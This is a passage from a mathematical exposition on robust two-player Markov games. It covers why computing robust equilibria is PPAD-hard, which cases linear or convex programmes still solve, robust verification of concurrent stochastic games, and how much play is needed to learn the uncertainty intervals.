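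At every pair of policies $(x,y)$, the robust payoffs are therefore $x^\top Ay$ and $x^\top By$, as in the original game, so the two games have the same exact and approximate equilibria. Building the new game takes a few additions and halvings per entry.

Any two-player game with payoff matrices $A$ and $B$ is the sum of a zero-sum game, $(A-B)/2$, and a common-interest game, $(A+B)/2$, in which both players receive the same amount. In the reduction, the nominal payments form the zero-sum part. The uncertainty creates the common interest, because a wider interval lowers both players' worst-case payoffs by the same amount.

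The problem is PPAD-hard even when both players consider the same set of models, the game is exactly zero-sum in every model, and the payoff intervals take only four forms. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* recounts Chen, Teng and Valiant's result that approximating an equilibrium of a two-player game is already hard when every payoff is 0 or 1. After subtracting 1 from those payoffs, the reduction yields a game in which each payment is either exactly 0 or lies in $[0,1]$, $[-1,0]$ or $[-1,1]$.

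### Battle of the sexes as a zero-sum game

In battle of the sexes, two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. Each gets 2 for meeting at its favourite, 1 for meeting at the other's favourite and 0 for going alone. Subtracting 2 from everything gives

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&-2\\-2&-1\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}-1&-2\\-2&0\end{pmatrix},\quad r^\star=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0&-0.5\end{pmatrix},\quad \rho=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&2\\2&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

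In the resulting zero-sum game, the payment from player 2 to player 1 lies in these ranges:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 to 1 | −2 to 2 |
| Row 2 | −2 to 2 | −1 to 0 |

The nominal game, which uses the midpoint of each range, is easy to solve. Row 1 gives player 1 a higher payoff than row 2 in both columns, and column 2 gives player 2 a smaller loss than column 1 in both rows. The only equilibrium is row 1 and column 2, with a payoff of 0.

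With the uncertainty, that cell is a bad place for both players, since each may lose 2 there. Player 1 can move to row 2, where it loses at most 1, and player 2 can move to column 1, where it also loses at most 1. The robust game has three equilibria, and this cell is not one of them:

| Robust equilibrium | Player 1's robust payoff | Player 2's robust payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1, column 1 | 0 | −1 |
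| Row 2, column 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Row 1 with probability 2/3, column 1 with probability 1/3 | −4/3 | −4/3 |

Both players want to reach one of the two cells where the payment is fairly predictable, but they disagree about which one. Uncertainty has turned the zero-sum game into a coordination problem, and a player cannot infer this from the nominal game alone.

### Why two pessimists are harder than one

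Worst-case planning for a single decision-maker remains a convex problem, and it is a linear programme when the set of possible errors is described by linear inequalities. A fictitious opponent, called Nature, picks the errors and gains what the decision-maker loses, so the two play a zero-sum game.

In a two-player game, each player still has an easy problem once the other's policy is fixed, and can also compute the policy with the best guarantee against any opponent. In the example, player 1 guarantees itself −4/3 by playing row 1 with probability 1/3, and player 2 guarantees itself −4/3 by playing column 1 with probability 2/3. Two such policies would form an equilibrium in an ordinary zero-sum game, but they do not here. Against player 2's policy, row 1 gives player 1 a robust payoff of −2/3 and row 2 gives −5/3, so player 1 gains 2/3 by always playing row 1. Player 1's linear programme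 is based on player 2 choosing the column that is worst in table $A$, but player 2 chooses its column using table $B$.

The sum of the two players' possible gains locates the difficulty exactly. A pair of policies is an equilibrium when this sum is zero:

$$G(x,y)=\max_k\,(Ay)_k+\max_\ell\,(x^\top B)_\ell+2\,x^\top\rho\,y .$$

The first two terms are the best payoffs the players could reach by deviating, and the last is minus the sum of their current payoffs. Without uncertainty, $\rho=0$, because one player's current payoff cancels the other's. The remaining sum of a maximum of linear functions of $y$ and a maximum of linear functions of $x$ is convex, and a linear programme minimises it. With uncertainty, the products $x_k\,y_\ell$ remain, and $G$ need not be convex. If $\rho$ is a sum of a row term and a column term, the products drop out and the hardness disappears.

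In the example, $G$ is zero at both pure equilibria. Halfway between them, where both players toss a fair coin, each player can gain 1/4 by deviating, so $G=1/2$. Any point between two solutions of a linear programme is also a solution, so no linear programme in the players' policies can have exactly the robust equilibria as its solutions.

The game can be just as hard when only player 1 guards against errors and player 2 treats the nominal payments as certain. Suppose the nominal payments are $-B$, and player 1 fears they may be too high by up to $-(A+B)$. Then player 1 plans with table $A$ and player 2 with table $B$, so every two-player game appears again. One player being more cautious than the other is enough to stop the payoffs they plan with from cancelling.

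The same argument applies to regularised games. By the previous section's equivalence, the interval game is a zero-sum game with $x^\top\rho\,y$ subtracted from each player's payoff. This game is PPAD-hard even though the regulariser is linear in each player's own policy. An entropy bonus, which depends only on a player's own policy, does not make a two-player zero-sum game PPAD-hard.

### Uncertain transitions

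Transitions matter only if there are at least two steps and two states, and that is enough for hardness. Let the payments at the last step depend only on the state: in state $g$ player 2 pays player 1 the amount $M$, and in state $b$ it receives $M$. Choose $M$ as large as the largest absolute entry of $A$ and $B$. The first step has no payments, but its joint action affects the next state. After row $k$ and column $\ell$, the probability of moving to $g$ lies between

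$$\frac12\Big(1+\frac{A_{k\ell}}{M}\Big)\quad\text{and}\quad\frac12\Big(1-\frac{B_{k\ell}}{M}\Big).$$

If the probability is $p$, the expected payment at the last step is $M(2p-1)$. Player 1's worst case is the lower end of the interval, where the expected payment is $A_{k\ell}$. Player 2's worst case is the upper end, where the expected payment is $-B_{k\ell}$ and player 2's payoff is $B_{k\ell}$. The game at the first step is therefore the original game $(A,B)$, and the actions at the last step do not matter. The uncertainty set is $(s,a)$-rectangular because each joint action has its own interval.

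For battle of the sexes, $M=2$ and the probability of reaching $g$ has these ranges:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1/2 to 3/4 | 0 to 1 |
| Row 2 | 0 to 1 | 1/4 to 1/2 |

The players know every payment and disagree only about the chance of winning, yet the robust equilibria are the three in the earlier table.

McMahan and colleagues state this theorem for two states and two steps, but their printed construction does not prove it. In that construction, the last-step payments depend on the actions taken at that step, and every first joint action may lead to either state. Each last-step state is then an ordinary zero-sum game with a fixed value. Whatever the players do at the first step, player 1's worst case is the state with the lower value and player 2's is the one with the higher value. Their first actions therefore affect only the known rewards, and linear programmes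 solve the whole game. The proof works if the last payments are constant and the first actions set the intervals, as above.

Longer games have the same problem, since any of their stage games may be of this kind. In games without a last step, stationary equilibria can be hard to compute even without any uncertainty.

The hardness also limits learning. Blanchet and colleagues (2023) gave a method that learns robust equilibria of $(s,a)$-rectangular games from a modest amount of data, but McMahan and colleagues point out that it relies on a subroutine that solves the estimated game. Unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time, no such subroutine can run in polynomial time on all $(s,a)$-rectangular games.

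### What can still be computed

Since the stage games of an $(s,a)$-rectangular game are ordinary matrix games, any method for two-player games applies to them. With interval uncertainty and rational data, the Lemke–Howson method finds an exact equilibrium. On the battle-of-the-sexes example it takes only a few steps. Starting from row 1, it moves to column 1, the best reply, and stops because row 1 is the best reply to column 1. Starting from row 2, it ends at row 2 and column 2. On larger games it can take exponentially many steps.

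*Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (Chen, Deng and Teng, 2007) studies smoothed complexity, the expected running time after small random changes to the worst possible input. It proves that no algorithm for two-player games has polynomial smoothed complexity unless randomised algorithms can solve every PPAD problem in polynomial time. So, unless they can, slightly perturbing the ends of the intervals, as noisy data would, does not make the robust game easy in general.

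Much depends on the accuracy the players want. Suppose that they ignore the uncertainty and play an equilibrium $(x,y)$ of the nominal game, which a linear programme finds. If player 1 deviates to $x'$, its nominal payoff does not rise, so its robust payoff rises by at most

$$x^\top\rho\,y-x'^\top\rho\,y\;\le\;\max_{k,\ell}\rho_{k\ell}-\min_{k,\ell}\rho_{k\ell},$$

and the same bound holds for player 2. When the intervals have similar widths, the nominal equilibrium is already a good approximate robust equilibrium, even if all of them are wide. In battle of the sexes the bound is 1.5, and each player can in fact gain 1, which is half the range of the payoffs. The hard cases are those in which the players want an error smaller than the variation in the uncertainty.

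For any fixed error $\epsilon$, an algorithm by Lipton, Markakis and Mehta finds an $\epsilon$-approximate equilibrium in quasi-polynomial time. In a game with $N$ actions per player, each player can draw about $(\log N)/\epsilon^2$ actions at random from its policy in any equilibrium and mix equally over its draws. With positive probability, the result is an $\epsilon$-approximate equilibrium, because averages over that many draws are close to the true expectations for all $N$ actions at once. The algorithm therefore tries every pair of action lists of that length and checks each one, which takes time about $N^{(\log N)/\epsilon^2}$. It needs only the two worst-case tables, so it works unchanged for interval uncertainty.

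Robust games with linked errors are not, in general, ordinary two-player games, but finding their approximate equilibria is still in PPAD. If the uncertainty set is a polytope with a short list of corners, one can add a "nature" player for each original player. Each nature chooses a corner, possibly at random, and receives the negative of its player's payoff. If nobody in this four-player game can gain more than $\epsilon$ by deviating, then player 1 can gain at most $\epsilon$ against its nature's current choice. That choice is within $\epsilon$ of the worst case, so player 1's robust payoff can rise by at most $2\epsilon$. The same holds for player 2. Finding an approximate equilibrium of a game with a fixed number of players is in PPAD, so this robust problem is too.

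Balls and other curved sets have no finite list of corners, but one can use the theory of concave games, which Rosen introduced in 1965. In a concave game, each player's payoff is continuous in all policies and concave in that player's own policy. The previous section showed that robust payoffs have both properties. Becker and colleagues report that Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) proved that computing an equilibrium is PPAD-complete for further classes of concave games. By that result, computing an equilibrium of a robust stage game should be in PPAD as long as the worst case can be computed in polynomial time.

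For a Markov game, backward induction solves one such problem for each state and step. Buss and Johnson proved in 2012 that any problem solvable with a polynomial number of calls to a solver for a PPAD problem is itself in PPAD, so solving the whole game is also in PPAD. Robustness can therefore make a zero-sum game as hard as a general two-player game, but under these conditions no harder.

### How the lower bounds stand in December 2026

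PPAD-hardness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm only if some PPAD problem cannot be solved in polynomial time. If P equalled NP, every PPAD problem could be, because proposed solutions are easy to check. P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when Lance Fortnow wrote in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he believed the two classes differ but saw no good approach to a proof. Even a proof that they differ would leave open whether every PPAD problem has a polynomial-time algorithm.

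The PPAD-hardness results in this section do not depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted in October 2026. ETH held that 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a logical formula whose clauses have three terms each, needs time $2^{cn}$ for some constant $c>0$, where $n$ is the number of variables. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new algorithms run in time $2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$. The PPAD-hardness proofs translate End-of-Line into games and never use ETH. *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD*, written after the refutation, still starts from the PPAD-completeness of two-player games.

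The lower bound for constant error does assume a kind of exponential hardness. The assumption is a version of ETH for PPAD, usually called PPAD-ETH. Under it, finding another end of an End-of-Line graph takes time $2^{\tilde\Omega(n)}$, where $n$ is the total length of the two programs that describe the graph and the tilde allows the exponent to be smaller than $n$ by a factor of any fixed power of $\log n$. Assuming PPAD-ETH, Rubinstein's *Settling the Complexity of Computing Approximate Two-Player Nash Equilibria* proves that for some constant $\epsilon>0$, finding an $\epsilon$-approximate equilibrium of an $N\times N$ game takes time $N^{(\log N)^{1-o(1)}}$. By the reduction above, the same bound applies to robust zero-sum games.

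*Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* notes that the new algorithms do not directly contradict the hypothesis, because they save only factors in the exponent that this allowance covers. They would refute a stricter version that required time $2^{cn}$ for some constant $c>0$. If the two programs are written as circuits with $n$ logic gates, a 3-SAT formula with $O(n)$ variables can express the condition that a given string is another end of a line, and fixing the string's bits one by one then finds such an end. The new algorithms therefore solve End-of-Line in time $2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$, which is less than $2^{cn}$ for every $c>0$ once $n$ is large.

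Rubinstein's bound keeps its form as well. The reduction behind it turns programs of length $n$ into a game with roughly $N=2^{\sqrt n}$ actions, so time $2^n$ corresponds to $2^{(\log N)^2}=N^{\log N}$. Dividing the exponent $n$ by a power of $\log n$ divides the exponent $\log N$ by a power of $\log\log N$, which the $o(1)$ in the bound already covers. An algorithm for End-of-Line would undermine the bound only if it reduced the exponent to $n^{1-c}$ for some constant $c>0$. Even then, it would remove only the evidence for the bound and would not give a faster algorithm for games, because the reduction goes only from End-of-Line to games.

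For other problems, Brunner and colleagues propose replacing ETH with the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt introduced in 1990. It states that no algorithm solves satisfiability for inputs of length $L$ in time $2^{L^{1-\varepsilon}}$, for any $\varepsilon>0$. They show that many lower bounds based on ETH still hold under this hypothesis, with an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent. The hypothesis cannot replace PPAD-ETH, because End-of-Line might be much easier than satisfiability. However, PPAD-ETH does imply the Satisfiability Hypothesis, by the same translation into 3-SAT.

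The evidence for hardness at constant error has grown stronger in one respect. Researchers had conjectured a "PCP theorem for PPAD", which says that some PPAD problems stay hard even when a solution may violate a small constant fraction of its local conditions. OpenAI proved it in 2026, with a reduction that increases problem size only slightly more than linearly. *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (2026) had used this conjecture together with PPAD-ETH to rule out algorithms that run in time $N^{((\log N)/\epsilon^2)^{1-c}}$ for any constant $c>0$. That result should now need only PPAD-ETH. Under this assumption, the exponent in the algorithm of Lipton, Markakis and Mehta would be close to the best possible in its dependence on both $\epsilon$ and $N$.

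For two players, a gap remains between the small constant error at which Rubinstein's bound applies and the larger error that polynomial-time algorithms can guarantee. For games with more players, and assuming PPAD-ETH, *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* extends quasi-polynomial hardness to every constant error below 1, with the number of players depending on the error.

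## When both players face the same worst case

The hardness in the previous section arose because each player feared a different model. Suppose instead that a single adversary, nature, picks the model, and always picks it against player 1. Player 2 gains whatever player 1 loses, so player 2 and nature want the same thing and act as one side. In a single stage game with nominal payments $r^\star$ and possible errors $\mathcal R$, player 1 solves

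$$\max_x\;\min_y\;\min_{E\in\mathcal R}\;x^\top(r^\star+E)\,y .$$

Player 1 has the same robust payoff as before, but player 2's payoff is now minus player 1's. In effect, player 2 has become an optimist who expects the model that suits it best.

### One linear programme per state and step

If the uncertainty set is $(s,a)$-rectangular, the worst case for each joint action is again a single number. Let $V$ be player 1's value at the next step. For row $k$ and column $\ell$ the worst case is

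$$W_{k\ell}=\min_{(r,P)\in\,\mathcal U_{s,h,k\ell}}\Big[r+\sum_{s'}P(s')\,V(s')\Big],$$

and the stage game is an ordinary zero-sum matrix game with entries $W_{k\ell}$. The linear programme from the first section solves it, with $W$ in place of $A$. Backward induction therefore needs one linear programme for each state and step, plus the small minimisation inside each entry.

In the two-step game where Up and Left lead to state $x$ with probability between 0.6 and 1, the matrix has rows $(2.2,\,0)$ and $(0,\,1)$. Player 1 plays Up with probability 5/16 and guarantees itself 11/16. When each player had its own worst case, player 1 played Up with probability 1/4 in equilibrium. That policy guarantees player 1 only 0.55, which is what it gets if player 2 always plays Left.

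The same linear programme gives player 2 a policy that plays Left with probability 5/16, but this policy protects player 2 only if nature chooses the transitions that favour player 2. If Up and Left always lead to $x$, player 1 can play Up every time and get an expected payoff of 15/16. To protect itself, player 2 has to solve a separate linear programme with 3 in the top-left corner. It then plays Left with probability 1/4, and its expected loss is at most 3/4. Together, the two programmes show that the value of the ordinary game lies between 11/16 and 3/4, whichever model in the set is true.

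### When the errors are linked

With an $s$-rectangular set, the worst errors depend on the policies, so no single table contains the worst case. Player 1's problem is still convex. Fix a policy $x$. For any given error table, player 2's expected payment is linear in $y$, so some single column is a best reply. Player 1 therefore needs to consider only one column at a time:

$$\max_x\;\min_\ell\; g_\ell(x),\qquad g_\ell(x)=\min_{E\in\mathcal R}\sum_k x_k\,(r^\star_{k\ell}+E_{k\ell}).$$

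Each $g_\ell$ is a minimum of linear functions of $x$, so it is concave, and so is the pointwise minimum of the $g_\ell$. Maximising that minimum over the set of policies is therefore a convex programme. If linear inequalities describe $\mathcal R$, duality turns each inner minimum into a maximum over extra variables, and the problem becomes a single linear programme. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describes the same step for a single decision-maker and notes that the extra constraints may rule out every deterministic policy.

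For norm balls the result is especially simple. The earlier penalty was $\alpha\lVert x\rVert_p\lVert y\rVert_q$, and a single column has $\lVert y\rVert_q=1$, so player 1 maximises

$$\min_\ell\,(x^\top r^\star)_\ell-\alpha\lVert x\rVert_p .$$

The product of the two policies, which made the game with separate worst cases difficult, has gone.

In the stage game with rows $(3,\,0)$ and $(0,\,1)$, if the squared errors sum to at most $0.4^2$, player 1 still plays Up with probability 1/4 and guarantees itself about 0.434. The errors would have to be about four times larger before player 1 changed its policy. If player 2 mixed its columns 1/4 and 3/4, player 1's worst-case expected payoff would be 0.5. Player 1 does worse against a single column because nature can then put all the errors in that column.

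The order of moves now matters. If player 2 had to announce its probabilities, and nature one error table, before player 1 chose, the best they could do would be to hold player 1 to 0.4875, with Left played 3/16 of the time. They can hold player 1 to less when they move second, because nature can then fit its errors to the column player 2 uses. Grand-Clément shows that the order makes no difference with one decision-maker and a convex set. In that case, nature can replace a random choice between models with their average. Here the random choice is between pairs of a column and an error table, and combining the average column with the average table does not reproduce it.

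The argument also works for games with several steps. Grand-Clément treats evaluating a fixed policy as a decision problem for an adversary who chooses a model at each state. With player 2 included, the adversary chooses a column as well as a model. Backward induction then solves one convex programme per state and step, using player 1's values throughout.

### Verifying games with uncertain transitions

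Researchers in formal verification call Markov games concurrent stochastic games. They try to prove statements such as "this drone reaches its target with probability at least 95%, whatever the other aircraft do". *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) extends such proofs to games in which each transition probability lies in an interval. Each transition is either impossible in every model or has an interval with a positive lower end, so the same transitions are possible in every model. The intervals for different joint actions are independent, which makes the uncertainty set $(s,a)$-rectangular.

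The method covers four objectives:

- the probability of reaching a target within $k$ steps;
- the total reward over $k$ steps;
- the probability of ever reaching a target;
- the expected reward collected before reaching it.

In the zero-sum case, He and Parker add an intermediate state after every joint action, where player 2 acts for nature and picks the next-state distribution. Player 2 needs to consider only the corners of the set of possible distributions, because its objective is linear in the distribution. The result is an ordinary finite zero-sum game, which has a value by known theorems. This value equals player 1's robust value and is the same whether nature moves before or after the players.

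The algorithm does not need to build the larger game. For each joint action, it gives every next state its lowest allowed probability, then assigns the remaining probability to the states that are worst for player 1, worst first, up to their caps. Suppose three next states are worth 0, 1 and 5 to player 1, with probability intervals $[0.2,0.5]$, $[0.1,0.6]$ and $[0.2,0.4]$. The lower ends use up half of the probability. The first state takes another 0.3 and the second takes the last 0.2, so the expected value is $0.3\times1+0.2\times5=1.3$. Most of the computation in this step is sorting the states. A linear programme then solves the matrix game.

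With a fixed number of steps, the computation is backward induction, and nature's choice may change with the number of steps left. In one example, an action reaches the target with probability at least 0.5 and otherwise leads back to the same state or to a dead end. With one step left, the split between returning and the dead end doesn't affect player 1's chance of success. With two steps left, returning gives player 1 a second try. If nature sets the probability of returning to 0.4, player 1 succeeds with probability 0.7 by repeating the action. Nature's best choice lowers the probability of returning to 0.2 and player 1's chance of success to 0.6.

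For the two objectives without a step limit, the algorithm repeats the same update until the values settle. Each round takes polynomial time, but the number of rounds can be exponential. The stopping rule is based on how much the values changed in the last round, which does not bound the remaining error. The polynomial-time guarantee therefore applies only to the objectives with a fixed number of steps.

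### General-sum games in the same framework

When the players' interests are not opposed, it is unclear whose payoff a single adversary should minimise. He and Parker let nature minimise the sum of the two players' payoffs. They also require the policies to form a Nash equilibrium in every model in the set, which is a stronger condition than the robust Nash equilibrium used so far.

Such policies may not exist. Suppose player 2 alone chooses between two actions that reach its target with unknown probabilities $p$ and $q$, and that the intervals for $p$ and $q$ overlap. Whatever policy player 2 follows, it would do better under some model by changing it. He and Parker state that in zero-sum games these equilibria coincide with the optimal policies against a shared adversary. The example above is a counterexample when player 1 wants player 2 to fail, because optimal policies then exist but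 the stronger kind of equilibrium does not. Their results on the value of the game do not depend on this claim.

Minimising the sum can also miss a player's own worst case. For example, suppose two players each choose $A$ or $B$, and if both choose $B$ they receive $2p$ and $1-p$, where $p$ lies between 0.2 and 0.4. Nature picks $p=0.2$, which makes the sum smallest. Player 2 then gets 0.8, more than the 0.7 it would get by switching to $A$, so it stays. At $p=0.4$ it would get only 0.6 and would switch. The algorithm therefore enumerates the equilibria of each stage game under nature's choice, discards any that some player would leave in some model, and keeps the one with the highest worst-case total. Enumeration can take exponential time. If no equilibrium survives, the algorithm stops without an answer, as happened in one of the benchmarks.

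He and Parker added both methods to PRISM-games, a program for verifying stochastic games, and widened each uncertain probability in existing benchmarks by 0.01 or 1/257 in either direction. They used a laptop-class processor with 16 GB of memory. The table gives the verification time in seconds.

| Benchmark | Type | States | Exact probabilities | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two robots on a 12×12 grid | zero-sum | 20,450 | 3.9 | 7.2 |
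| User-centric network | zero-sum | 104,897 | 3,526 | 3,729 |
| Aloha radio protocol | zero-sum | 2,237,981 | 4,670 | 4,261 |
| Two robots on a 12×12 grid | general-sum | 20,450 | 8.6 | 2,896 |
| Medium access | general-sum | 33,886 | 1,148 | 6,109 |

In zero-sum games, uncertainty at most roughly doubled the running time, and on the largest Aloha game it reduced it because the values converged in fewer rounds. The network game took almost as long as an Aloha game with over twenty times as many states because its players have more actions, which makes its matrix games larger. In general-sum games, filtering equilibria adds to the running time, which rose more than three-hundredfold on the robot grid.

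Small errors add up over a long game. On the 12×12 grid, one robot's guaranteed probability of reaching its goal in 12 steps without a crash fell from 0.52 to 0.42, although no transition probability changed by more than 0.01. On a 4×4 grid with four steps, it fell only from 0.81 to 0.77.

Some of the published values are not worst-case guarantees. Where the first side minimises an expected cost, the worst case should raise the value, but the published value is lower with intervals than with exact probabilities, for example 4.54 against 4.65 in the largest Aloha game. The run times are still a fair guide, because computing the true worst case would only require sorting the next states in the opposite order.

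### Learning the intervals from play

The uncertainty set can be estimated from repeated play. *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) gives a bound on how much play is enough for two-player general-sum games. PAC, or "probably approximately correct", means that with probability at least $1-\delta$, the output is within $\epsilon$ of what it should be.

A central learner controls both players. It is given the rewards and which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. After $n$ visits to a state and joint action, it forms a ball around the observed transition frequencies, with a radius of roughly $\sqrt{|\mathcal S|/n}$ in $\ell_1$ distance. It then directs both players towards the state-action pairs they have visited least, using a pessimistic estimate of the chance of reaching them. Once the balls are small enough, it solves the robust game.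 It returns either an $\epsilon$-approximate equilibrium, with a total payoff within $\epsilon$ of the best exact equilibrium if one exists, or a certificate that no exact equilibrium in stationary policies exists.

Up to logarithmic factors, the number of plays of the game that the learner needs is at most

$$\frac{R_{\max}^2\,H^4\,|\mathcal S|^2\,|\mathcal A|}{p_{\text{reach}}\;\epsilon^2}.$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of joint actions, and $p_{\text{reach}}$ is the probability that players trying to reach the hardest-to-reach pair of state and joint action succeed under an unfavourable model. An error of size $d$ in the transition probabilities can change a player's payoff over $H$ steps by up to $\tfrac12R_{\max}H^2d$. Keeping this change below a fixed fraction of $\epsilon$ requires a radius of order $\epsilon/(R_{\max}H^2)$, and therefore about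 $R_{\max}^2H^4|\mathcal S|/\epsilon^2$ visits to each pair. There are up to $|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|$ pairs, and each visit may take about $1/p_{\text{reach}}$ attempts.

On variants of one small game, the number of plays grew with exponents of 1.44 in the number of states, 0.89 in joint actions, 3.94 in the horizon and 2.11 in $1/\epsilon$, all close to or below those in the bound. Even a game with four states, four joint actions and three steps needed 5.9 million plays at $\epsilon=0.2$. The theorem bounds only the number of plays and assumes a solver that finds a robust equilibrium whenever there is one. For general-sum games, the available solver enumerates equilibria. A learner that needs only player 1's guarantee in a zero-sum game with a fixed number of steps can use the linear programmes instead. That guarantee holds in the real game if the true model is in the set.

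### Guarantees and predictions

The shared-adversary model gives a value that player 1 can guarantee. Player 1's computed policy earns at least this value against every opponent and in every model in the set, even if the opponent knows the true model and player 1 does not. This suits a designer who has to certify the one side they control, such as the operator of a network under attack. The designer does not need to know what the attacker believes.

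The shared-adversary model poorly describes games in which both players distrust their model of the environment, the case that *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) and McMahan and colleagues study. For example, two companies might train competing agents in the same imperfect simulator. Neither has any reason to hope that the simulator's errors favour it, so neither will be optimistic in the way the shared-adversary model assumes player 2 is.

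In the battle-of-the-sexes game of the previous section, the shared-adversary model gives player 1 its guarantee of −4/3, but player 1 does better in two of the three robust equilibria. The guarantee is a lower bound on what player 1 gets in every robust Nash equilibrium, since player 1 could switch to its guaranteed policy and get at least that much. A linear programme computes this bound, but it does not identify which equilibrium the players will reach or provide a way to find one.

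## One-stage games in which the uncertainty splits between the players

If both players distrust the model, the difficulty in a one-stage game comes from products of the two policies inside the penalties. McMahan and colleagues therefore look for uncertainty sets whose penalties contain no such products. They call a game player-decomposable if each player's support function is a term in that player's own policy plus a term in the opponent's:

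$$\sigma_{\mathcal R_1}(-xy^\top)=\Omega_1(x)+\Gamma_1(y),\qquad \sigma_{\mathcal R_2}(-xy^\top)=\Omega_2(y)+\Gamma_2(x).$$

They also require that one can compute the terms in polynomial time.

### The opponent's term drops out

Player 1's robust payoff is $x^\top r^\star y-\Omega_1(x)-\Gamma_1(y)$. When player 1 compares its own policies, $y$ is fixed, so $\Gamma_1(y)$ is the same for all of them and cannot affect the choice. For the same reason, player 2 can ignore $\Gamma_2(x)$. Both players' best responses then come from one function,

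$$L(x,y)=x^\top r^\star y-\Omega_1(x)+\Omega_2(y),$$

which player 1 maximises over $x$ and player 2 minimises over $y$. This is a zero-sum regularised game, in which each player pays its own regulariser and receives the opponent's. $L$ is concave in $x$ and convex in $y$, and the robust equilibria are its saddle points, the pairs at which neither player can move $L$ in its own favour alone.

The sum of the players' possible gains, which need not be convex for general interval uncertainty, is now

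$$G(x,y)=\max_{x'}\big[x'^\top r^\star y-\Omega_1(x')\big]+\max_{y'}\big[-x^\top r^\star y'-\Omega_2(y')\big]+\Omega_1(x)+\Omega_2(y).$$

Each maximum is over functions that are linear in the remaining variable, so $G$ is convex and its minimisers, the equilibria, form a convex set. To get the players' robust payoffs from the value of $L$ at an equilibrium, one has to put $\Gamma_1$ and $\Gamma_2$ back and remove the opponent's regulariser.

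### Convexity is enough

McMahan and colleagues' definition also requires all four terms to be strongly convex, so each must stay convex after a small multiple of the squared 2-norm is subtracted. This excludes some of the paper's own example sets. For instance, if every reward may be wrong by up to $\alpha$, the penalty is the constant $\alpha$, which is not strongly convex.

Ordinary convexity is enough, and for a fixed uncertainty set $\Omega_1$ and $\Omega_2$ always have it. The shape of $\Gamma_1$ and $\Gamma_2$ doesn't matter, because they drop out. Player 1's half of the saddle point solves

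$$\max_x\Big\{\min_y\big[x^\top r^\star y+\Omega_2(y)\big]-\Omega_1(x)\Big\}.$$

The inner minimum is concave in $x$, as in the game against a shared adversary, so this is a convex programme.

When the terms are linear, say $\Omega_1(x)=\sum_k a_kx_k$ and $\Omega_2(y)=\sum_\ell b_\ell y_\ell$, the game is an ordinary matrix game with entries $r^\star_{k\ell}-a_k+b_\ell$. Piecewise-linear terms also lead to a linear programme. Garg, Jiang and Mehta (2011), in *Bilinear Games*, study games in which each player picks a point from a polytope and the payoffs are linear in each player's point, and they note that linear programming solves the zero-sum ones. A penalty such as $\alpha\max_k x_k$ fits this form if player 1 also chooses a number $t$, at least as large as every $x_k$, and pays $\alpha t$. If player 2's penalty is $\beta\max_\ell y_\ell$, player 1 solves

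$$\max\; v-\alpha t\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_k x_k r^\star_{k\ell}+w_\ell\ge v\ \text{ for every }\ell,\quad x_k\le t\ \text{ for every }k,$$

where $x$ is a policy and the numbers $w_\ell\ge 0$ sum to $\beta$. The $w_\ell$ appear because $\beta\max_\ell y_\ell$ is the largest value of $\sum_\ell w_\ell y_\ell$ over all such $w$.

If $\Omega_1$ and $\Omega_2$ are strongly convex, the equilibrium is unique and simple iterative methods converge faster. Entropy is strongly convex, and so is the 2-norm on the set of policies, where its curvature is at least $1/n$ for a player with $n$ actions. The penalty $\alpha\max_kx_k$ is not strongly convex.

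### Which balls split

Suppose that player 1 considers error tables whose columns can each be any member of one set $C$, independently of the other columns. There is one column $e_\ell$ for each action of the opponent. Because the opponent's probabilities sum to 1,

$$\sigma_{\mathcal R_1}(-xy^\top)=\max_{e_1,e_2,\dots\in C}\;\sum_\ell y_\ell\,\langle -x,e_\ell\rangle=\sum_\ell y_\ell\,\sigma_C(-x)=\sigma_C(-x).$$

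The penalty depends only on $x$ because the worst column of errors is the same for every $\ell$. Player 1 therefore in effect guards against errors in the value of its own actions, whatever the opponent does. Player 2's opponent chooses rows, so the errors in player 2's payoffs must be independent across rows instead of columns. The set behind the KL regulariser restricts each column separately, so it has the form needed for player 1.

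If $C$ is a ball of radius $\alpha$ in the $p^*$-norm, the penalty is $\alpha\lVert x\rVert_p$. An L1 ball on each column gives $\alpha\max_kx_k$, an L2 ball gives $\alpha\lVert x\rVert_2$, and an L∞ ball gives the constant $\alpha$. If the radius $\alpha_\ell$ differs between columns, perhaps because the player has more data about some of the opponent's actions than others, the penalty becomes $\lVert x\rVert_p\sum_\ell\alpha_\ell y_\ell$, which is again a product of a term in $x$ and a term in $y$ unless $p=1$.

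McMahan and colleagues say that L1 and L∞ balls qualify. For L∞ balls it makes no difference whether the ball limits each column or the whole table, but for L1 balls it does. If the absolute errors in the whole table sum to at most $\alpha$, the penalty is $\alpha\max_kx_k\max_\ell y_\ell$. To see that it does not split, compare four pairs of policies. For any sum of a term in $x$ and a term in $y$,

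$$\sigma(x,y)-\sigma(x',y)-\sigma(x,y')+\sigma(x',y')=0 .$$

With two actions each, let $x$ and $y$ be pure and let $x'$ and $y'$ be fair coin tosses. The left side is $\alpha(1-\tfrac12-\tfrac12+\tfrac14)=\alpha/4$.

The norm-ball theorem in the paper needs a correction as well. It states that the ball $\lVert E\rVert_{\infty\to p}\le\alpha$ gives player 1 the penalty $\alpha\lVert x\rVert_p$. By the paper's own lemma on dual norms, this ball gives

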